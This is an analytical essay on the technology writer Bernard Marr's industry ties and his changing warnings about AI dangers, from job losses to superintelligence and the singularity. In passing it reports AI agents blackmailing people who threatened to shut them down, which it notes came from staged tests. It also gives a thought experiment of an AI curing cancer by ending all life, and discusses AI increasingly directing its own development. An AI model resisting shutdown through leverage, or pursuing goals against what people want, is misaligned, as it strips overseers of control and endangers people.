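An article from June 2023 illustrates the conflict of interest. *How IBM And Microsoft Are Working Together To Help Create Future-Proof Organizations*, which Marr published on his website, presents the two companies' partnership as a way to modernise old computer systems. Both companies appear on his list of partners. That doesn't prove that either paid for the article, but a manager choosing a supplier would want to know about the connection, because a writer who hopes for more work from IBM has a reason to go easy on it. He could do that without writing anything false, by leaving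 out a failed project or not calling a dissatisfied customer.

Forbes's editorial standards forbid contributors to accept payment or favours from companies featured in their coverage. Contributors must avoid conflicts of interest or discuss them with an editor, and articles must disclose any arrangement Forbes approves. Marr's sales pages mention Forbes as a credential but don't offer Forbes articles for sale, and no source here shows him breaking the rules. However, Forbes's editors have no say over his own LinkedIn posts and newsletters.

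Marr would probably begin his defence by pointing to his access. In his biography, he argues that research, work with senior leaders and constant contact with his audience give him a "unique vantage point". The argument has some merit. A vendor's executives may explain a product to him in more detail than they would to an outsider, and he can pass that on to managers who would never get to meet them. If he also discloses in the article who paid, readers can take that into account.

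Labeling an article as sponsored helps readers, but they still can't know what the writer would have said without the sponsor. The label also won't appear on an unsponsored article he writes about the same company the following week.

Marr has some protection against favouring one supplier because he works with so many rivals. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle all compete to sell cloud computing, and he would gain little by favouring one over the other four. He is more likely to be biased towards buying technology in general. All five companies benefit when managers feel they must act quickly, and none earns anything when a company decides to make do with a spreadsheet. Even so, Marr has sometimes advised companies to make do with what they have, as when he told them to start with the cheap data they already had.

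## What has he told business readers about the dangers of AI?

Despite his work for technology companies, Marr has been warning readers about AI since 2014, sometimes in stronger language than his evidence supported. He has named different main dangers over the years, including mass unemployment, superintelligent machines and the power of whoever controls those machines, and has rarely explained why he changed his mind.

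### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Marr uses three terms to discuss the future of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do almost any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and drive their own development. In *What Is The Singularity And Are We There Yet?* (Marr, 2026), he calls AGI "a level of capability" and describes the singularity as what could happen next.

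He traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better one. Suppose the first such machine needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs six months for the next design, and the machine after that needs three. Ten designs take just under two years, and the last machine is about a thousand times as fast as the first. This assumes that improvements don't get harder to find and that nobody has to wait for chips or test results. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

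Marr defined the singularity differently in *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence, Or Is It Just Hype?* (Marr, 2024), as the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours. A machine that outperformed people at everything but still needed them to decide how to improve it would meet this definition but not the 2026 one.

### A hundred million jobs

Marr's first warnings were about jobs. In *Is artificial intelligence the biggest threat to jobs?*, a December 2014 World Economic Forum article, he called the replacement of workers by machines "a real threat to society and the human race". He mentioned Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears of uncontrolled AI, but ended by warning that unemployment would be enough to destroy us, even with no all-knowing machine, if people kept handing jobs to computers without better education and training.

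One of his examples was Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in China. It was installing 30,000 robots a year and its chief executive wanted a million, which would take more than 33 years at that rate. Marr said a million robots would displace at least a million workers.

Marr attributed his largest figure to the economist Brian Arthur, who used the term "second economy" for the business that computers do with each other without a worker. According to Marr, Arthur estimated that it would be as large as the first economy by 2025 and remove the need for as many as 100 million jobs.

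*The second economy* (Arthur, 2011), the essay that set out the idea, contains no estimate of jobs lost. Arthur made a "very rough estimate" of the digital economy's size. If digital technology adds 2.4% a year to output, it doubles the economy in 30 years, so by 2025 the digital part would be as large as the whole American economy was in 1995. He expected it to match the physical economy in about two decades, or around 2031. He worried about jobs and thought computers were taking far more of them than India and China were. But he expected the system to adjust, perhaps through new kinds of work or shorter working weeks, and saw the main problem as sharing out the wealth. Marr may have taken the 100 million figure from somebody else's summary.

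Weeks later, in January, Marr brought the date forward in *How will the "second economy" affect jobs?* (Marr, 2015). He asked whether the second economy would wipe out 100 million jobs and answered, "It's possible it already has." In July 2015, the Forum republished the December article as *What impact will artificial intelligence have on our jobs?*, with almost the same text and an added promotion at the end for Marr's free case studies of companies using big data.

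The forecast was wrong under any interpretation that would justify Marr's alarm. Arthur was writing mainly about the United States, where employment was about 147 million when Marr wrote and above 160 million in 2025, according to official figures. A net loss of 100 million jobs would have put two in three American workers out of work. If Marr meant jobs lost worldwide, before counting new ones, the forecast is hard to rule out because so many jobs come and go in a decade. But that total would show very little about whether workers were worse off.

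His general worry has proved more accurate for some young workers. US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its 2022 peak and September 2025, according to Quartz, while the number of older developers kept growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds signs that AI is affecting the youngest workers in exposed occupations most, although evidence for the whole economy is "early and mixed". Technology companies had hired heavily before 2022 and then cut back, so AI probably explains only part of the fall. In January 2015, Marr had given programming as an example of the highly paid work that would survive.

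The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders' office gives the same figure with a later deadline, warning that AI could replace "nearly 100 million jobs" over the next ten years.

### From fifteen risks to the end of life

By 2023 Marr had a much longer list of worries but was less worried about AI's effect on work. Marr (2023) published the list on Forbes on 2 June, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and then on his own site as *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence*. It starts with systems that nobody can interpret, biased decisions and threats to privacy. It then covers cyberattacks, job losses, misinformation and an arms race between countries, and ends with the risk that AI could destroy humanity.

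Marr gives most risks a paragraph or two and a one-sentence remedy. He says companies should invest in fairer algorithms and more diverse data to address bias, and test and monitor their systems to address unintended consequences. He doesn't rank the risks, and some overlap. For example, concentration of power is number 6 but also comes up under economic inequality, number 9.

Some entries also look at a danger from the seller's side. Marr warns that opaque AI may lead people to distrust it and resist adopting it, but being refused a loan by a system that nobody can explain is a more serious harm. Under job losses, he now cites unspecified evidence that AI and other technologies will create more jobs than they eliminate.

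Seventeen months later, he wrote a separate article about the last item on the list, *Why Artificial Superintelligence Could Be Humanity's Final Invention* (Marr, 2024). He called the path to superintelligence "likely inevitable" and told readers to concentrate on preparing for it. His example was a system told to eliminate cancer, which might decide that the most efficient solution is to end all life, since only living things get cancer.

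The example is a good introduction to what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. The system in the story acts without malice, on a goal that leaves out something everyone took for granted, that the patients should survive. Marr's explanation is weaker than his example. He blames a superior logic that "we can't foresee or understand", but he has just set out that logic in one sentence that any reader can follow.

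A superintelligent machine would probably know that nobody wants cancer cured this way, but it could still do it if it wasn't built to act on what people want. Similarly, a tobacco company can understand that its customers want to live and still sell them cigarettes.

Marr's view of how likely this danger is has shifted back and forth. In July 2024 he reported that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity between 2029 and 2045, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the necessary computing power was centuries away, and the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that it would ever happen. Marr concluded that it was "far from certain when, or indeed if" it would come. By November, he considered superintelligence likely inevitable. In *7 Terrifying AI Risks That Could Change The World* (Marr, 2025), published the following August, he put runaway AI last, behind jobs, environmental harm,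 surveillance, weapons, intellectual property and misinformation. He described it as "a more distant and perhaps fanciful threat", though not one to ignore.

Marr found runaway AI more fanciful in August 2025 than in November 2024, even though AI had become more capable in the meantime. A better explanation than new evidence is that he adjusts his tone to the article. One headline was about humanity's final invention, and the other was for a list of seven fears aimed at general readers.

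He was more playful in *Where Will Artificial Intelligence Take Us In The Future?* (Marr, 2024), which offers "ideas rather than predictions" for the next hundred years. It imagines a man called Carlos living in a megacity in 2074, where algorithms ration his food and travel according to his behaviour. Twenty years later, poverty has vanished and nobody has to work. Marr doesn't explain how this change happens.

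### Present dangers and concentrated power

In May 2026 Marr argued in *When Does AI Become Too Dangerous To Ignore?* (Marr, 2026) that the most pressing risks of AI are "more grounded in the here and now" than the out-of-control superintelligence people may imagine when they hear that AI is dangerous. He listed attacks on energy and communications networks, lost jobs, bad decisions by AI agents, and people coming to depend on chatbots for thinking or for company.

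The last risk he described, which he called "particularly insidious", is that those who control the most powerful AI could gain extraordinary economic, political or even military power over everyone else. In 2023 his main concern about concentrated power was that it would increase inequality and limit the variety of AI products. The new concern is far more serious, and it applies to some of the companies that have hired him.

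His evidence is mixed. He cites a directly relevant evaluation, which found that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could launch sophisticated cyberattacks on businesses. He also mentions reports of AI agents blackmailing people who threatened to shut them down, but doesn't say that the best-known cases came from tests Anthropic had staged with fictional companies. And he writes that the people building AI "think they should stop", citing a 2023 petition with more than 33,000 signatures. Most signatories didn't run AI laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay Marr relies on most, was asking for guardrails to come faster.

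Marr never answers the question in his title. He doesn't name a capability or an amount of harm that would make AI too dangerous to keep developing.

### Has the singularity begun?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that we were already in it. In September 2026, Marr told readers to be cautious about such claims from people who sell AI. He wrote that we are "not there yet", but that failing to prepare would be "a serious mistake".

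Marr wrote that the key test is whether AI can improve itself without human direction. He accepted Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, but pointed out that humans still set the goals and reviewed the results. He was right to separate writing code from directing the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that figure doesn't show who decides what to build either.

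A more relevant measure appeared about two weeks after his article. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Leading means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

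This isn't the singularity by Marr's key test, because people were still supervising the work. But in the same article he gives a second version of the test, in which the singularity begins when AI can find improvements, make them and repeat the process "with progressively less human involvement". A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks a lot like the beginning of that. Marr can't keep both versions, because the first describes a finished process and the second a trend that Anthropic's figures suggest is already under way.

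Companies also disagree about what counts as self-improvement. According to ABC News, some include any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others use the term only for AI that does it alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that developers have for years used each generation of models to help build the next.

Marr's other reasons for saying "not yet" are less convincing. He notes that AI lacks a robust understanding of the physical world, but designing a better model mostly takes mathematics, code and computer experiments. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) gave a more precise reason a month earlier. A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from what it does. That rules out a model that rewrites itself as it runs, but not one that designs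 and trains its successor, which is the process I. J. Good described.

Marr returned to the topic later in the year with "What Happens When AI Learns To Improve Itself?". He opens by suggesting that AI's most dramatic leap could come when humans are "no longer doing all of the improving". Claude has already met that condition, which is much less demanding than AI needing no human direction.

### Who should deal with it?

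Marr wants companies, researchers and governments to address the dangers of AI. He says companies should use AI responsibly, which *AI Strategy* covers in more detail than his articles do. In the summer of 2026, he also gave them a commercial reason to do so in "Why Responsible AI Could Be Your Biggest Competitive Advantage". That reason applies only when customers can tell which companies use AI responsibly.

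In 2024 he suggested that employers pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs and that governments explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He also wanted investment in safety research, ethical frameworks and international cooperation to deal with superintelligence. In 2026 he said governments were responsible for "drawing lines in the sand" while protecting competitiveness, but he doesn't say where the lines should go or who would enforce them. His position had changed considerably since 2013, when he wanted less legislation and more common sense.

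In the same May article, Marr wrote that AI engineers were unlikely to find an answer themselves, and that expecting them to would be "a disastrous mistake". In his view, safe AI also means businesses and societies in which people can use it safely. Eighteen months earlier, he had put safety research first among his remedies.

The two positions are consistent if he means that engineers can't deal with the dangers alone. Who gets to control the most powerful models and what happens to people whose jobs disappear are political questions that no laboratory discovery will decide. He allowed for this in his 2024 article, where he wrote that the challenge "isn't just technical".

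In 2026 he dropped the "just" and wrote that managing the risks "isn't a challenge for technology or technologists". Taken literally, that contradicts the earlier article and is wrong. If nobody knows how to build a system that would cure cancer without killing the patients, a good company culture won't make it safe. A government could ban the system, but someone would need the technical knowledge to recognise which systems to ban. Even Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which he praises in the 2026 article, involves engineering work, because it looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure that AI could attack.

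### Lists and borrowed opinions

In most of these articles, Marr takes a question that is in the news, divides it into short numbered or headed parts, reports what well-known people think and ends with advice to prepare. This method is useful for managers who know little about AI. The 2023 list takes a few minutes to read and introduces privacy, bias, security and legal liability, any of which could come up in a meeting with a supplier. He defines his terms in plain English and usually includes both optimists and pessimists. He has also begun to write about failures, which his books mostly left out. His 2026 articles include "5 Big AI Failures That Show What Can Go Wrong" and one on how the payments company Klarna's use of AI agents backfired.

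The method works badly for deciding which risks matter most. If a company can afford to deal with only one of two risks, it might have to choose between a 20% chance of losing £50,000 and a 1% chance of losing £5 million. The expected loss is £10,000 for the first and £50,000 for the second, so the company should spend the money on the second, even though it is less likely. A manager can't see that from a list that gives each risk a paragraph but no probability or cost. Such a list also can't help a voter decide how much attention to give a small chance of human extinction.

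Much of the opinion is also hard to check. Marr begins the May 2026 article with an account of how OpenAI nearly delayed ChatGPT over safety worries, introduced with "As the story goes." He then gives a different explanation for the company's decision, introduced with "Some say," and doesn't name a source for either. In July 2024 he wrote that "many very intelligent people" think AI could become a real danger to us, without explaining what had convinced them. He gives readers few of the arguments they would need to take a side in the debate.

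Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, made a riskier prediction in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said it is "more likely than not" that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to make a better version of itself completely autonomously. Clark works for a company that sells AI, so Marr's warning about sellers applies to him. But his forecast has a date and a rough probability, so it will count against him if no such system exists in January 2029, whereas nothing that happens by then could count against "likely inevitable".
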